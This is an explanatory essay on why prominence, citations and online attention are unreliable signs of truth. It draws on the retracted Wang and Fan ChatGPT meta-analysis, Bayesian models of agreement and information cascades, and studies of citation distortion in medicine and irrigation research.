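# Attention as a Proxy for Truth in AI-Assisted Judgment

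## What does it mean to treat attention as a sign of truth?

People accept most claims without checking them. A school official choosing software has no time to rerun the studies behind it, and usually relies on signs that are easier to see, such as how many papers cite a finding, how many outlets covered it, and whether everyone seems to know it already. A proxy is something easy to observe that stands in for what one wants to know, and attention is a very common proxy for truth. Language models, which are trained to predict text and used to answer questions and write, learn from text written and shared by people with the same habit. So we need to ask when attention is a good guide to truth, both for the models and for the people who rely on them.

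Attention here means notice from individuals or the public. Most current language models also contain an unrelated component called attention. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that this component helps a model pick out the most relevant parts of its input, such as the words that matter most to a sentence's meaning.

### A study of ChatGPT in the classroom

In May 2025, *Humanities & Social Sciences Communications* published a meta-analysis by Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan of Hangzhou Normal University on whether ChatGPT helps students learn. It pooled the results of 51 studies from November 2022 to February 2025. Wang and Fan reported a large positive effect on learning performance (g = 0.867) and moderate positive effects on students' perception of their learning and on higher-order thinking (both about 0.46). The statistic g is the difference between two groups' average scores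 divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.867 means the average student with ChatGPT scored higher than about four in five students without it.

The paper drew almost 400,000 online accesses within a month, Ben Williamson, who lectures in digital education at the University of Edinburgh, recalled in 404 Media's *'Nature' Publisher Retracts Paper on the Benefits of ChatGPT in Education* (2026). A year after publication, the journal's site showed 492,000 accesses, 270 citations and an online attention score of 1025, the highest among the journal's articles of similar age, according to Government Technology's *Science Journal Retracts Oft-Cited Paper on Positive Impact of ChatGPT* (2026). Plagiarism Today's *Study Claiming AI Helps Students Learn Retracted* (2026) puts the citations above 500. The two citation counts probably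 come from databases that cover different sets of citing works.

The journal had already withdrawn the paper on 22 April 2026, a date *Color Me Confounded* (Lawson, Martella and colleagues, 2026) also gives. The notice, as 404 Media quotes it, cited "discrepancies in the meta-analysis" that undermined the editor's confidence in the analysis and its conclusions. It added that the authors had not responded to correspondence about the retraction, and gave no further detail.

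Critics had described the problems in detail long before. In *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025)*, Ingebrigtsen and Lukic (2025) of the Arctic University of Norway reported numerous data extraction errors. They urged the editors to consider retraction after two weeks of correspondence with Wang and Fan had resolved nothing. According to Plagiarism Today's summary, they found that Wang and Fan's own chart of results indicated an effect closer to 0.5 than to 0.867, and that the pooled studies included one that had been retracted. The Finnish researcher Ilkka Tuomi noticed that Wang and Fan had copied the search pattern of an earlier meta-analysis, including its spelling mistakes. A separate reanalysis, *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT*, found no evidence of a benefit after adjusting for the tendency of positive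 results to be published more easily than null ones.

Lawson and colleagues re-examined the underlying studies and found that many had mixed the use of ChatGPT with other differences in teaching, so nobody could tell which of the two had helped the students.

Roughly four fifths of the accesses came in the first month, before the Norwegian critique came out. The retraction followed most of a year later.

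### What the counts measured

A citation is a reference in one scholarly work to another. Authors cite papers they rely on, papers whose methods they borrow and papers they think are wrong, and a citation count includes all of these. Lawson and colleagues cite Wang and Fan repeatedly while criticizing the evidence in detail. In a database that covers the critical article, this adds one to the citation count of Wang and Fan's paper and makes it more prominent.

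The online attention score is an even looser sign of truth. Altmetric, the company that computes it, describes it as a weighted count of mentions in places such as news reports, blogs, policy documents and social media. It does not include scholarly citations. Altmetric explains that a newspaper article adds more than a blog post, and a blog post more than a post on X. A post on X also carries extra weight if it comes from a doctor whom other doctors follow. The score therefore roughly accounts for who is talking, but not for whether they are right. Digital Science's *The Altmetric Score is Now the Altmetric Attention Score* (2016) explained that the new name would signal volume and likely reach, as opposed to quality or impact. Hostile mentions also raise the score. Wang and Fan's paper stood at 365 after a month, and some of its later rise to 1025 may well come from people posting about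 its errors.

A retraction is a journal's formal withdrawal of a published paper. The Committee on Publication Ethics, whose guidelines many publishers follow, defines it as a way to correct the literature and alert readers to articles so seriously flawed that nobody can rely on their findings, in a passage quoted in MDPI's *Amending the Scientific Record*. Journals instead issue a correction for a small error that leaves the conclusion standing, and an expression of concern when the doubts are serious but the evidence is inconclusive. Fraud is one ground for retraction, but clear evidence that findings are unreliable is enough. Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines* also lists, among the current grounds, a meta-analysis whose conclusions rest on content that a journal has since corrected or retracted. The quoted wording of the Wang and Fan notice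 alleges no misconduct. A retraction does not remove a paper from circulation, and many retracted papers continue to be cited.

### Prominence and reliability

Prominence is how much attention a claim, paper or source has received, whether measured by citations, links, audience or repetition. A source's reliability is how often what it says is true, and a finding's reliability is how likely the finding is to hold when someone checks it independently. Wang and Fan's paper was very prominent but turned out to have little reliability.

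Part of the paper's standing came from its association with a more famous journal. *Humanities & Social Sciences Communications*, which published it, belongs to the Nature Portfolio, a group of journals that share a website with *Nature*, their flagship. Government Technology first reported that the study had appeared in *Nature* itself, and later corrected the story. Even publication in *Nature* would have been weak evidence that the paper was right, because a journal's record reflects the quality of its average paper and is little guide to whether two particular authors extracted their data correctly.

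The truth of the claim "AI helps students learn" does not depend on Wang and Fan, and the claim has continued to gain support of a kind since the retraction. Barshay (2026) reports in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* that by October 2026 there were 39 meta-analyses of AI in education, all favourable. Patrick O'Neill, who teaches at Ivy Tech Community College in Indiana, audited 14 of them and found serious conceptual and statistical flaws. Together, those 14 papers have more than 3,000 citations and gain about 200 a month.

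How much thirty-nine agreeing papers add to the evidence from one depends on whether they could have disagreed. According to Barshay, O'Neill found that two thirds of the calls for papers on AI in education specifically invited work on its benefits. This makes null results less likely to enter the pool, so the papers can agree for reasons that have little to do with AI's effects in classrooms.

None of this shows that the claim is false. In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, František Bartoš and colleagues examined 1,840 effect sizes from 67 meta-analyses and found strong evidence of severe publication bias, along with extreme variation between studies. They still think a benefit is plausible, but they conclude that the existing evidence is too weak to support concrete recommendations (quoted by Williamson in *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education*, Code Acts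 in Education). A teacher who took the retraction as proof that ChatGPT does not help would be reading too much into one paper, much as its admirers did in May 2025.

### Where prominence enters an AI-assisted judgment

Suppose this teacher asks a chatbot whether ChatGPT improves students' results. Prominence can affect her conclusion at three points: in the text the model learned from, in how the system chooses and weighs the documents it looks up, and in how she reads the answer.

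Developers first collect and clean a huge amount of text, much of it from the internet. In the main stage of training, the model predicts a piece of text from what comes before it, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the actual text. The algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, which are the strengths of its internal connections, so that similar predictions will be closer to the text next time. Nothing in this procedure labels a sentence true or false. A claim that appears on ten thousand pages has far more chances to shape the weights than a correction that appears on one. True statements often appear more frequently than false ones, which is a large part of why the method produces so much usable knowledge.

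Later stages reduce the effect of frequency but don't remove it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers filter out duplicate data. However, a filter that catches copied pages is likely to miss the same claim in different words. Developers also train models further by rewarding answers that people prefer, or answers that can be verified as correct, as in mathematics and programming, but no such automatic check exists for whether a teaching tool works. The date of the training text also matters. A model whose training text ended in the summer of 2025 would have been trained on the excitement over Wang and Fan but not on news of the retraction. Researchers sometimes rely on the link between fame and frequency themselves. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026), for example, uses citation counts as a practical proxy for how common a fact is, not for whether it is true.

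Retrieval means fetching documents when someone asks a question so that the model can base its answer on them. It can fix the problem of dates, since a search today could find the retraction notice. But a program has to choose a handful of pages out of millions, and if it ranks them by links or visits, the model receives the most prominent ones. The model must then weigh those pages. If it has five enthusiastic articles and one retraction notice, and goes by the number of pages on each side, it will give the wrong answer despite having all the necessary evidence. The observational study *What Drives Citations in Production Large Language Models* (2026) found that large incumbent brands do collect many citations from AI systems, though that alone does not show whether their pages are better or merely better known.

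The teacher sees a fluent answer with links under it. She may count the links, or recognise the name *Nature* in one of them, and check nothing further. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes automation bias, a tendency to trust the output of AI systems without enough scrutiny, and early evidence that reliance on AI tools can encourage it. If the teacher then repeats the answer on the school's website, later models may learn from her page and later searches may find it.

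The same paper can also have an influence at all three points. The model's training text may mention it many times, the search may return it first, and the teacher may remember it from LinkedIn. These feel to her like three separate confirmations, but they all rest on one faulty calculation.

### Why a proxy can work on average and still fail

Attention is evidence of truth when people check a claim before they pass it on, or when they use it and would notice if it failed. A wrong value for the boiling point of water, for example, would not last long in textbooks. The strength of this evidence depends on how often true claims become well known, divided by how often false claims do. If true claims in a field are four times as likely as false ones to become well known, learning that a claim is well known multiplies the odds that it is true by four. If true and false claims are equally likely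 to become well known, the ratio is one, and being well known is no evidence that a claim is true, however many citations it has.

That ratio differs from subject to subject, and an average hides the difference. In a hypothetical example, a system answers 1,000 questions by always giving the most widely repeated answer. Of these questions, 900 concern long-settled matters, where the popular answer is right 98 per cent of the time, and 100 concern new or disputed matters, where it is right half the time. The system answers 882 of the first group and 50 of the second correctly, so it scores 93 per cent overall despite being wrong on half of the new or disputed questions, where people are most likely to want advice.

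Wang and Fan's subject was among the disputed hundred. ChatGPT was two and a half years old when the paper came out, and Tuomi told 404 Media that a decent study usually takes many months to set up and a year or more to publish. Schools wanted an answer, and companies selling AI to schools had a reason to share a favourable one, which Plagiarism Today says they did. Those pressures would have made the paper famous whether or not its arithmetic was sound. Copying makes attention even less reliable as a sign of truth. In an information cascade, people copy earlier choices and set aside their own evidence, so a thousand endorsements may reflect the judgement of only the first few people.

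Attention also attracts people who check the work. Williamson was criticising the paper within a month. Fewer researchers would probably have checked an obscure meta-analysis with the same errors, and those errors might have stood indefinitely. Prominence that has lasted through years of such scrutiny is better evidence that a paper is right than the same number of citations gathered in a few months, but a citation count alone does not distinguish the two.

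## When is wide agreement good evidence?

The supporters of a claim may have tested it or passed it on unread, and counting them doesn't show which. Probability theory shows how much each kind of support is worth.

### From one opinion to ten

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for changing one's confidence in the light of new evidence. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

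new odds = old odds × (chance of this evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of this evidence if the claim is false)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Suppose a woman has no idea whether the answer to a question is yes or no, so her odds on yes are 1. She asks a man who gets such questions right 60 per cent of the time, and he says yes. The chance that he would say yes is 0.6 if yes is correct and 0.4 if it isn't, so the likelihood ratio is 1.5. Her odds rise to 1.5, a probability of 60 per cent. If a second person with the same record, whose mistakes are unrelated to the first man's, also says yes, her odds rise to 2.25, or 69 per cent. After ten such people have all said yes, her odds are 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58 to 1, or 98 per cent.

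Suppose the other nine copied the first man. Once he had said yes, they were certain to say yes too, whether or not it was correct. Each of their answers has a likelihood ratio of 1, so her confidence should stay at 60 per cent. If she mistakes the copies for independent opinions, she will be 98 per cent sure of answers that are wrong 40 per cent of the time.

When independent people of equal reliability disagree, each supporter multiplies the odds by 1.5 and each opponent divides them by 1.5, so only the difference between the two sides matters. A split of 55 to 45 is therefore as strong as 10 to 0. Such a narrow majority can be this strong because a hundred people with separate evidence hold a lot of information between them, even if each knows little.

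The French mathematician Condorcet published his jury theorem in 1785. It concerns an odd number of voters choosing between two answers, one of them correct. If each voter has the same chance of being right, that chance is above one half, and the votes are independent, then the majority in a group of three or more is right more often than a single voter. Adding voters brings the majority's accuracy closer to certainty. If each voter is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 65 per cent of the time with three voters, 75 per cent with eleven and 98 per cent with 101. If each voter is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority less accurate. When each is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority of 101 voters is right about 2 per cent of the time.

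The theorem requires independence only in the sense that, once we fix the correct answer, learning one person's answer gives us no further information about the other's. Two reliable people can meet this condition and still often agree, because both tend to find the truth. Barnett points out in *Belief Dependence* that two students who each get five in six logic problems right must give the same answer at least two thirds of the time, even if they have never met. Copying breaks the condition, and so does a teacher who explains some topics badly, because her students will then get the same problems wrong.

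### Partly shared errors

Most real sources are neither copies nor fully independent. For numerical estimates, such as the size of an effect, there is a simple formula for the cases in between. Let n estimates have errors with the same variance (the average squared error, if the errors are centred on zero), and let the errors of any two have correlation r, where 0 means they have nothing in common and 1 means they rise and fall together exactly. The variance of the average of all n estimates is then the variance of a single estimate multiplied by (1 + (n − 1)r)/n. With m independent estimates, it would be the single variance divided by m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of estimates:

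m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If the errors in a hundred estimates have a pairwise correlation of r = 0.1, their average is about as accurate as the average of nine independent estimates (100/10.9). A thousand such estimates are equivalent to just under ten independent ones, and adding more can never exceed ten, because the limit is 1/r. Averaging cancels the errors that differ from one estimate to the next, but not the error they share.

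This is a reason for caution about the 39 favourable meta-analyses of AI in education. The correlation between their errors is unknown, but it could be large if they all draw on journals that prefer positive results. If it were 0.5, the 39 papers would carry about as much information as two independent ones. Even that may be an overestimate, because the formula assumes that errors average zero, and averaging would not remove a bias that raises every estimate.

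People can make the same error without copying each other. Barnett imagines millions of people who judge the sex of a chicken by its strut, a method that is right 90 per cent of the time and that nobody misapplies. Dawn uses head movements instead, which are also right 90 per cent of the time. She judges a chicken to be female, and the millions all judge it to be male. An onlooker who knows all this should think the two answers equally likely, because the millions have in effect run one test. A teacher who asks several chatbots the same question may be in a similar position, if their developers trained them on much the same text.

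Deciding for oneself therefore does not guarantee statistical independence. In *The Value of Independence Between Experts*, Wright (2024) criticises a purported proof by the philosopher Finnur Dellsén that groups of more autonomous experts are more reliable, partly because the proof treats autonomy and statistical independence as the same thing. Wright still values autonomy and differences in perspective because both bring more varied criticism into a group and make it less likely to settle on an error.

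Some kinds of dependence make agreement stronger evidence. Barnett describes two students, Beth and Chad, who are each right five times in six but have complementary strengths, so they never get the same problem wrong. They agree two thirds of the time, and when they do, they are certainly right. Real cases are rarely so neat, but agreement between researchers who usually find fault with each other's work can be stronger evidence than agreement between strangers.

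### How copying starts among careful people

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that people can end up copying each other even if they all reason perfectly and have no wish to conform.

In their basic model, people in a queue decide one at a time whether to adopt something, such as a new teaching tool. The tool is equally likely to be good or bad, and everyone gains by adopting a good one and loses by adopting a bad one. Each person has one private piece of evidence, or signal, which is correct with probability p. Each also sees what the people ahead chose, but not their evidence. Anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin.

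Let p = 0.6. The first person has only her own signal, so she adopts if it is favourable, and everyone after her can infer her signal from her choice. Suppose she adopts. If the second person's signal is also favourable, he adopts. If it is unfavourable, it cancels hers and he tosses a coin.

If the second person also adopts the tool, the third knows that the first signal was favourable and that the second probably was, though he may have adopted on a coin toss. The two adoptions together have a likelihood ratio of 12 to 7, so the tool is good with a probability of 63 per cent. If her own signal is unfavourable, that falls to 53 per cent, still above one half, so she adopts whatever her signal is. The fourth person therefore learns nothing from her choice and faces the same calculation as she did, as does everyone after him. This is called an information cascade, and in the basic model it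 never ends.

Two early rejections start a cascade of rejection in the same way. If the first two people choose differently, their choices cancel out and the third person is in the same position as the first. Even so, cascades start quickly. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that the chance that none has started after ten people is below 0.1 per cent, however weak the signals are.

When the tool is good, the first two people start a correct cascade 48 per cent of the time and a wrong one 28 per cent of the time. In the remaining 24 per cent, the process begins again. About 37 per cent (28/76) of the cascades that eventually form are therefore wrong. By symmetry, the share is the same when the tool is bad. The table compares cascades with a majority vote among eleven people who each rely on their own signal.

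| Accuracy of each signal | Eventual cascade is right | Majority of eleven independent votes is right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 63% | 75% |
| 70% | 75% | 92% |
| 80% | 86% | 99% |
| 90% | 94% | more than 99.9% |

When each person's evidence is weak, a cascade of any length is only slightly more accurate than one person acting alone. An onlooker who sees the first two people adopt the tool should be 63 per cent confident that it is good, and no more confident after a thousand others follow, because the later adopters' choices don't reveal their own evidence.

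The information would have survived if people had passed on their signals. In a version of the model where everyone can see the signals of those ahead, a long enough run of unfavourable signals changes people's minds. A teacher passes on a signal when she writes that she tried a tool with two classes and saw no change in their marks, but if she just forwards a link to a famous study, her colleagues see only her choice.

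Cascades are also fragile. Suppose that, after a thousand people have adopted the tool, someone publishes an unfavourable test no more accurate than a single private signal. The probability that the tool is good falls from 63 to 53 per cent, and the next person with an unfavourable signal of her own will reject it. One modest piece of public evidence is enough to make people use their own information again, whereas a little new information would not disturb conformity that rests on punishment or a wish to fit in.

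Bikhchandani and colleagues give an example from academic publishing. A referee who learns that another journal has rejected a paper has some reason to think less of it, and a third referee who learns of two rejections has more reason to. The paper may be good and the first referee mistaken, but each rejection makes the next one more likely. Citations can accumulate similarly when authors cite a paper because others have done so.

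Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested whether real people behave like this. Each participant privately saw a draw from one of two urns, without knowing which urn. The participants then announced in turn which urn they thought it was, and earned money for guessing correctly. When the early guesses matched, it was rational for later participants to follow them regardless of their own draws, and cascades formed in most of the periods where this situation arose. Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, replicated the experiment and extended it to groups deciding by majority rule and to a setting that rewarded people for conforming, as some real proceedings do. They also observed substantial cascades.

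These experiments show that people can fall into cascades in a setting designed to produce them. Outside the laboratory, people also talk, explain their reasoning and check claims, so a claim can become popular without a cascade. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a later review by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, describes a range of outcomes, from efficient pooling of information to a complete stop in learning from others.

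### Do followers add anything?

A person outside a field often has to choose between experts who disagree, and it is tempting to side with the larger group. In 2001 the philosopher Alvin Goldman argued that numbers alone do not justify this. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, set out his argument, which uses Bayes' rule. Suppose a guru believes a claim and a follower believes it too. The likelihood ratio for both beliefs together is the ratio for the guru's belief multiplied by a second one:

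chance that the follower agrees with the guru if the claim is true ÷ chance that the follower agrees with the guru if the claim is false

A blind follower agrees in either case, so this second ratio is 1 and the follower adds no evidence. The same is true of someone who repeats 80 per cent of the guru's claims, true and false alike. To add evidence, the follower must be more likely to agree when the guru is right than when the guru is wrong. That can happen if the follower has separate evidence, or checks the guru's reasons and would reject bad ones. A small group of experts who work this way can provide stronger evidence than a large group who don't.

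The philosopher David Coady argues in *When experts disagree* (2007) that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that the formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. His main example, as Alves and Posselt report it, is a weather forecaster whose followers know nothing about weather but do know her record. They may be good at judging forecasters even if they are bad at forecasting themselves. If many sensible people rely on her, an outsider has more reason to believe her.

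Suppose the forecaster is equally likely to be good, which means she is right 90 per cent of the time, or useless, which means she is right half the time. Her forecast of a cold day then deserves 70 per cent confidence. Now an outsider learns that a neighbour relies on her, and that this neighbour relies on 80 per cent of good forecasters and 20 per cent of useless ones. The forecaster is now 80 per cent likely to be good, and confidence in the cold day rises to 82 per cent, even though the neighbour hasn't checked the weather. But no number of such neighbours can raise confidence above 90 per cent, because their reliance is only evidence that the forecaster is good, and even a good forecaster is wrong one time in ten.

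Coady's example is a good objection to the idea that followers never count, but it is compatible with Goldman's ratio. From the outsider's point of view, the neighbour is more likely to agree with a true forecast than with a false one, because true forecasts come more often from good forecasters. The ratio is therefore above 1. *What to Believe Now* (Alexandra 2014), a review of Coady's book of the same title, discusses Coady's argument as applied to climate change and finds it persuasive. Most climate scientists accept that humans are causing climate change, and even those who rely on a few colleagues for this view are well placed to judge which colleagues are competent.

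The philosopher Jennifer Lackey reached a similar conclusion in 2013. People may rely entirely on a colleague's word and still assess how reliable the colleague is, watch for contrary evidence and compare the claim with what they already know. Lackey calls this autonomous dependence and holds that a belief formed this way gives the claim additional support. She agrees that someone who merely parrots an expert adds nothing, but she does not count that person as the expert's equal, because believing so uncritically is irrational.

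Barnett's test, which accounts for most of these cases, is whether we could have predicted the agreement. Suppose Chad copies Beth's answer in a logic exam. If he copies blindly, we knew he would agree, so his answer adds no evidence once we have hers. If he checks her work and catches half of her mistakes, he might have disagreed, so his agreement is some evidence that she is right. If Beth is right five times in six and Chad never spoils a correct answer, his agreement after checking raises confidence in her answer from 83 to 91 per cent. Agreement from an independent student as good as Beth would have raised it to 96 per cent.

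The hardest case for Barnett is when Chad copies Beth's answer without checking it, but first satisfies himself that she is good at logic. Lackey would count his agreement as extra support. Barnett replies that the support comes from Chad's favourable opinion of Beth. If we already know that opinion, we learn nothing more when he copies her, and if he falls ill and misses the exam, we still have the same reason to trust her. In practice the two views often recommend the same thing, because an outsider seldom knows in advance whom a follower has vetted. But Barnett's view has the advantage of making clear that the vetting and the copying shouldn't be counted as separate support.

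By Barnett's test, a summary can be the best single source and still add nothing to the sources it draws on. Suppose Dawn asks three good students, who worked separately, and adopts whichever answer most of them gave. If each student is right five times in six, Dawn is right about 93 per cent of the time, so hers is the best single answer to ask for. But it adds nothing for someone who has already seen the other three. Similarly, an article or a chatbot's answer that faithfully summarises five studies may be the best thing to read first, but it adds no evidence to those studies.

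### When the spread of a claim is evidence

When a claim passes from person to person, its popularity is evidence only if people pass on true claims more readily than false ones.

As Alexandra explains, Coady argues that communities filter even rumours, because people don't like to look gullible and are less likely to repeat what they find implausible. On his view, a rumour therefore usually becomes more credible as it spreads. Even a weak filter could have a large effect if people applied it independently. If each hearer passes on 50 per cent of true rumours and 45 per cent of false ones, a true rumour is about 8 times as likely as a false one to survive twenty such decisions. If false rumours are more exciting and the two percentages are reversed, a false rumour is about 8 times as likely to survive.

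Alexandra objects that what people find plausible depends on what they already believe. In medieval Europe, the false story that Jews murdered Christian children spread widely among people who hated Jews, because it fitted their other false beliefs. Each new believer judged the story with much the same prejudice as the last, so the number of believers was no evidence that it was true.

Workplace rumours are a better case for Coady. Alexandra cites research going back to the 1940s which found that they tend to be accurate and to become more accurate over time. Staff have a stake in whether a rumour is true, several of them are likely to know something relevant, and everyone knows whose word to trust. Few of the people who shared a study of ChatGPT in schools would have had these advantages, since most could not easily check its data and would have suffered little if they were wrong.

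## How do citations turn a guess into an accepted fact?

Unlike a rumour, a citation shows readers exactly where to check a claim. Often nobody checks, and the claim can then gain apparent support through a citation cascade, in which papers cite one another without adding data. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced one such cascade through the whole medical literature on a single claim.

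### A claim about muscle disease

Inclusion body myositis is a disease that damages the muscles. Beginning in the early 1990s, researchers proposed that patients' muscle fibres produce beta amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that it injures the fibres. By 2007 at least 200 articles had presented this claim as likely or established, and it was guiding research and treatment trials. Greenberg, a neurologist at Harvard Medical School, studied how the people who made the claim had supported it, without doing experiments to test whether it was true.

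He searched PubMed, an index of medical papers, and found 766 English-language papers that might mention beta amyloid or two closely related molecules in connection with muscle disease. Of these, 242 addressed whether the molecules were abnormally present in the muscle of patients with inclusion body myositis. He collected every statement on that question, along with the 675 citations attached to them. He recorded whether each paper contained data on patients' muscle, reviewed other people's work or described experiments on animals or cell cultures. He also classified each citation as supportive, neutral or critical. In the resulting network, each paper is a point and each citation is an arrow to the paper cited.

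Greenberg then measured each paper's authority with a method that the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg devised for ranking web pages. Every paper gets an authority score, which is the sum of the hub scores of the papers that cite it, and a hub score, which is the sum of the authority scores of the papers it cites. A program starts with equal scores, then repeatedly recalculates each set from the other and rescales them until they settle. The method uses only the citation links, so a paper with no data can get the highest authority score.

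All ten of the most authoritative papers supported the claim. Five described animal or cell experiments and one was a review, so only four had any data on whether patients' muscle contained the molecules. All four came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. Greenberg also found technical weaknesses in the four papers, including no count of affected fibres and chemical tests that could not reliably distinguish beta amyloid from the larger protein it is made from.

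### The data that few people cited

Six other papers had data that weakened or contradicted the claim. Three independent laboratories examined 35 patients between them and found no affected fibres in 28 and at most five in each of the other seven, although a typical muscle sample contains thousands. Two more papers, from the same laboratory as the four supportive ones, reported that two of the molecules also appeared in regenerating muscle in every other muscle disease examined, which made them poor candidates for a specific cause of this one.

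Greenberg uses the term citation bias for the systematic neglect of papers that conflict with a claim. Of the 214 citations to the ten data papers, 94 per cent went to the four supportive papers (about 50 each) and 6 per cent to the six critical ones (about two each). One laboratory had produced papers on both sides, so hostility to particular researchers can't explain the gap. The laboratory's members never cited one of their own critical papers in this context, although they cited other data papers about beta amyloid 104 times.

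To test how much this selection mattered, Greenberg simulated a network in which every supportive statement also cited equivalent critical findings available at the time. Five of the six critical papers then became authorities alongside the supportive ones. This result follows partly from the method, because extra citations tend to raise a paper's score. But it shows that the critical papers had not simply appeared too late to become authorities.

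### How seven times the citations made 777 times the paths

Between 1996 and 2007, the number of supportive citations grew sevenfold, to 636, and the number of supportive citation paths grew 777-fold, to 220,553. A path is any chain of one or more citations. If paper A cites B and B cites C, there are three paths: A to B, B to C, and A to C through B.

Paths multiply quickly as a literature gains new layers. Suppose ten papers each cite the same ten older papers, which makes 100 citations and 100 paths. If ten newer papers each cite all ten of the citing papers, and another ten each cite all ten of the newer ones, citations triple to 300 but paths increase 123-fold to 12,300, even if nobody has done another experiment. A true claim in a busy field could show the same growth, so the 777-fold rise does not by itself indicate error. But in this case all the data papers were about twelve years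 old by 2007, and the critical side had reached only 21 citations and 28 paths.

Support for a claim can grow without new data, which Greenberg calls amplification. It happens when authors support a claim about experimental results by citing reviews or other papers that contain no such results. One review lay on 63 per cent of citation paths in the network, and four reviews by the same research group lay on 95 per cent. No review mentioned the data against the claim. An author who relied on reviews could therefore have repeated the claim in good faith without learning that those data existed.

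Greenberg suggests that the belief spread through an information cascade. Such cascades are fragile in theory, but contrary evidence can break one only if the next person sees it. Here the contrary evidence was published but hardly anyone cited it, which may be why the belief lasted. Authors also had reasons to repeat the belief, because funders wanted a strong hypothesis based on current literature, and negative results are harder to publish.

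### Changes of meaning along the way

One of the critical papers found neither beta amyloid nor its precursor protein in three of five patients, and only a few affected fibres in the other two. Three later papers cited it as confirmation of the claim, which it did not support. Greenberg calls this citation diversion. Over ten years, those three citations grew into 7,848 supportive citation paths.

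He also followed a narrower claim, that beta amyloid accumulates before other abnormalities appear in the muscle. The order matters because a cause has to come before its effect. He found the claim in 27 papers, supported by 37 citations. Nine of the citations were dead ends, meaning that the cited paper did not discuss the order of events. Elsewhere the wording became firmer as it passed from paper to paper. One early paper said that certain deposits "may represent early changes", and a later paper cited it for the statement that the deposits precede the damage. Greenberg calls this citation transmutation, the conversion of a hypothesis into a fact through citation alone.

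Greenberg found the same habits in applications for public money. He obtained nine funded grant proposals from the US National Institutes of Health under freedom of information law, and found citation bias or invented support in eight. In one, the applicants justified their project by stating that the accumulation was an early event. They cited two papers, one that had offered this only as a hypothesis and another that called it likely and cited the first.

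Greenberg studied one claim, which he chose for its importance to patients, and did most of the coding himself, which required judging whether each sentence supported the claim. A colleague checked the extracted text and citations for 17 per cent of the papers, including all those with primary data, and Greenberg published the exact statements so that others could check the rest. He also had a stake in the field, because he was a muscle disease researcher with his own grants, assessing other researchers in a small specialty. The citation counts are fairly easy to verify, but his judgements about which data are weak deserve more caution, and a badly supported claim may still be true.

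### A five-sentence letter about opioids

In January 1980 the *New England Journal of Medicine* printed a letter from Jane Porter and Hershel Jick of Boston University Medical Center. They had looked through the records of 39,946 hospital patients, of whom 11,882 had received at least one narcotic. They found four reasonably well documented cases of addiction among patients with no history of it, about one for every 3,000 people given the drugs. The letter did not cover people who take opioids at home for months or years.

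*A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction* (Leung, Macdonald and colleagues, 2017) found 608 citations of the 1980 letter up to March 2017. Eleven other letters published in the same journal at about the same time had a median of 11 citations. Two reviewers independently read each article that cited the 1980 letter. Of these articles, 439 (72 per cent) cited it as evidence that addiction was rare in patients treated with opioids, and 491 (81 per cent) didn't mention that the patients it described had been in hospital. Citations rose considerably after the long-acting opioid OxyContin came on the market in 1995.

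In this case, hundreds of authors cited the source directly rather than through a long chain of reviews, and anyone who opened it could have read all five sentences in under a minute. The missing detail was that these were hospital patients, so the evidence did not show that long-term treatment was safe.

Researchers disagree about how much harm the letter did. David Juurlink, who led the analysis, called the letter "the key bit of literature" that helped manufacturers reassure doctors, CBS News reported. In *Limited evidence, faulty reasoning, and potential for a global opioid crisis*, Becker and Fiellin (2017) doubt that the letter alone had a profound effect on clinical care, and see it as typical of how drug companies and others exerted influence. Citation counts can't settle this, because they don't record what doctors read or why they prescribed. In recent years far fewer authors have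 cited the letter approvingly.

### How common are citation cascades?

Researchers have found similar patterns in other fields. In *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support*, Puy, Linga and colleagues (2025) applied Greenberg's approach to the claims that irrigation produces 40 per cent of the world's crops and takes 70 per cent of the fresh water people withdraw. They traced these figures through 3,693 documents. About 80 per cent of the citation paths for the crop figure, and 60 per cent for the water figure, ended in a document that either gave the figure without data or a source, or did not contain it. Only about 1.5 per cent of the documents cited in support had original data.

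Puy and colleagues also recalculated both figures from the available datasets and models. They estimated that 18 to 50 per cent of wheat and maize is grown under irrigation, and that irrigation accounts for 45 to 90 per cent of water withdrawals. Both famous numbers are therefore possible, but far less certain than their repetition suggests. Hedged statements became firm on 9 per cent of paths, but firm statements also became hedged on about 8 per cent. Some of the apparent drift towards certainty may therefore be careless paraphrase, which can weaken a claim as easily as strengthen it.

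A total count can hide selective citation. *A network analysis of the propagation of evidence* (Leng, 2018) examined 62 reviews that discussed four early trials of fat-controlled diets for people who already had heart disease. The one trial that supported the diets had 57 citations and the three that did not had 64 between them, which looks balanced. But 23 of the 28 reviews that favoured the diets cited only the supportive trial.

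Other literatures show much less distortion. A group at Maastricht University has studied several by listing every citation that publication dates allowed and testing what made a citation more likely. *Selective citation in the literature on swimming in chlorinated water* (Duyx, Urlings and colleagues, 2017) examined 36 articles on whether indoor pools cause childhood asthma. Authors had made 191 of 570 possible citations, favouring large studies, articles with new data and their own earlier work. They also cited articles that confirmed the link somewhat more often, but not robustly so. *Determinants of citation in the literature on diesel exhaust exposure* (Duyx, Urlings and colleagues, 2020) found that articles on diesel exhaust and lung cancer were cited more when their methods were better. After adjustment for study quality, supportive papers had only 1.3 times the odds of citation, and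 the margin of error included no difference.

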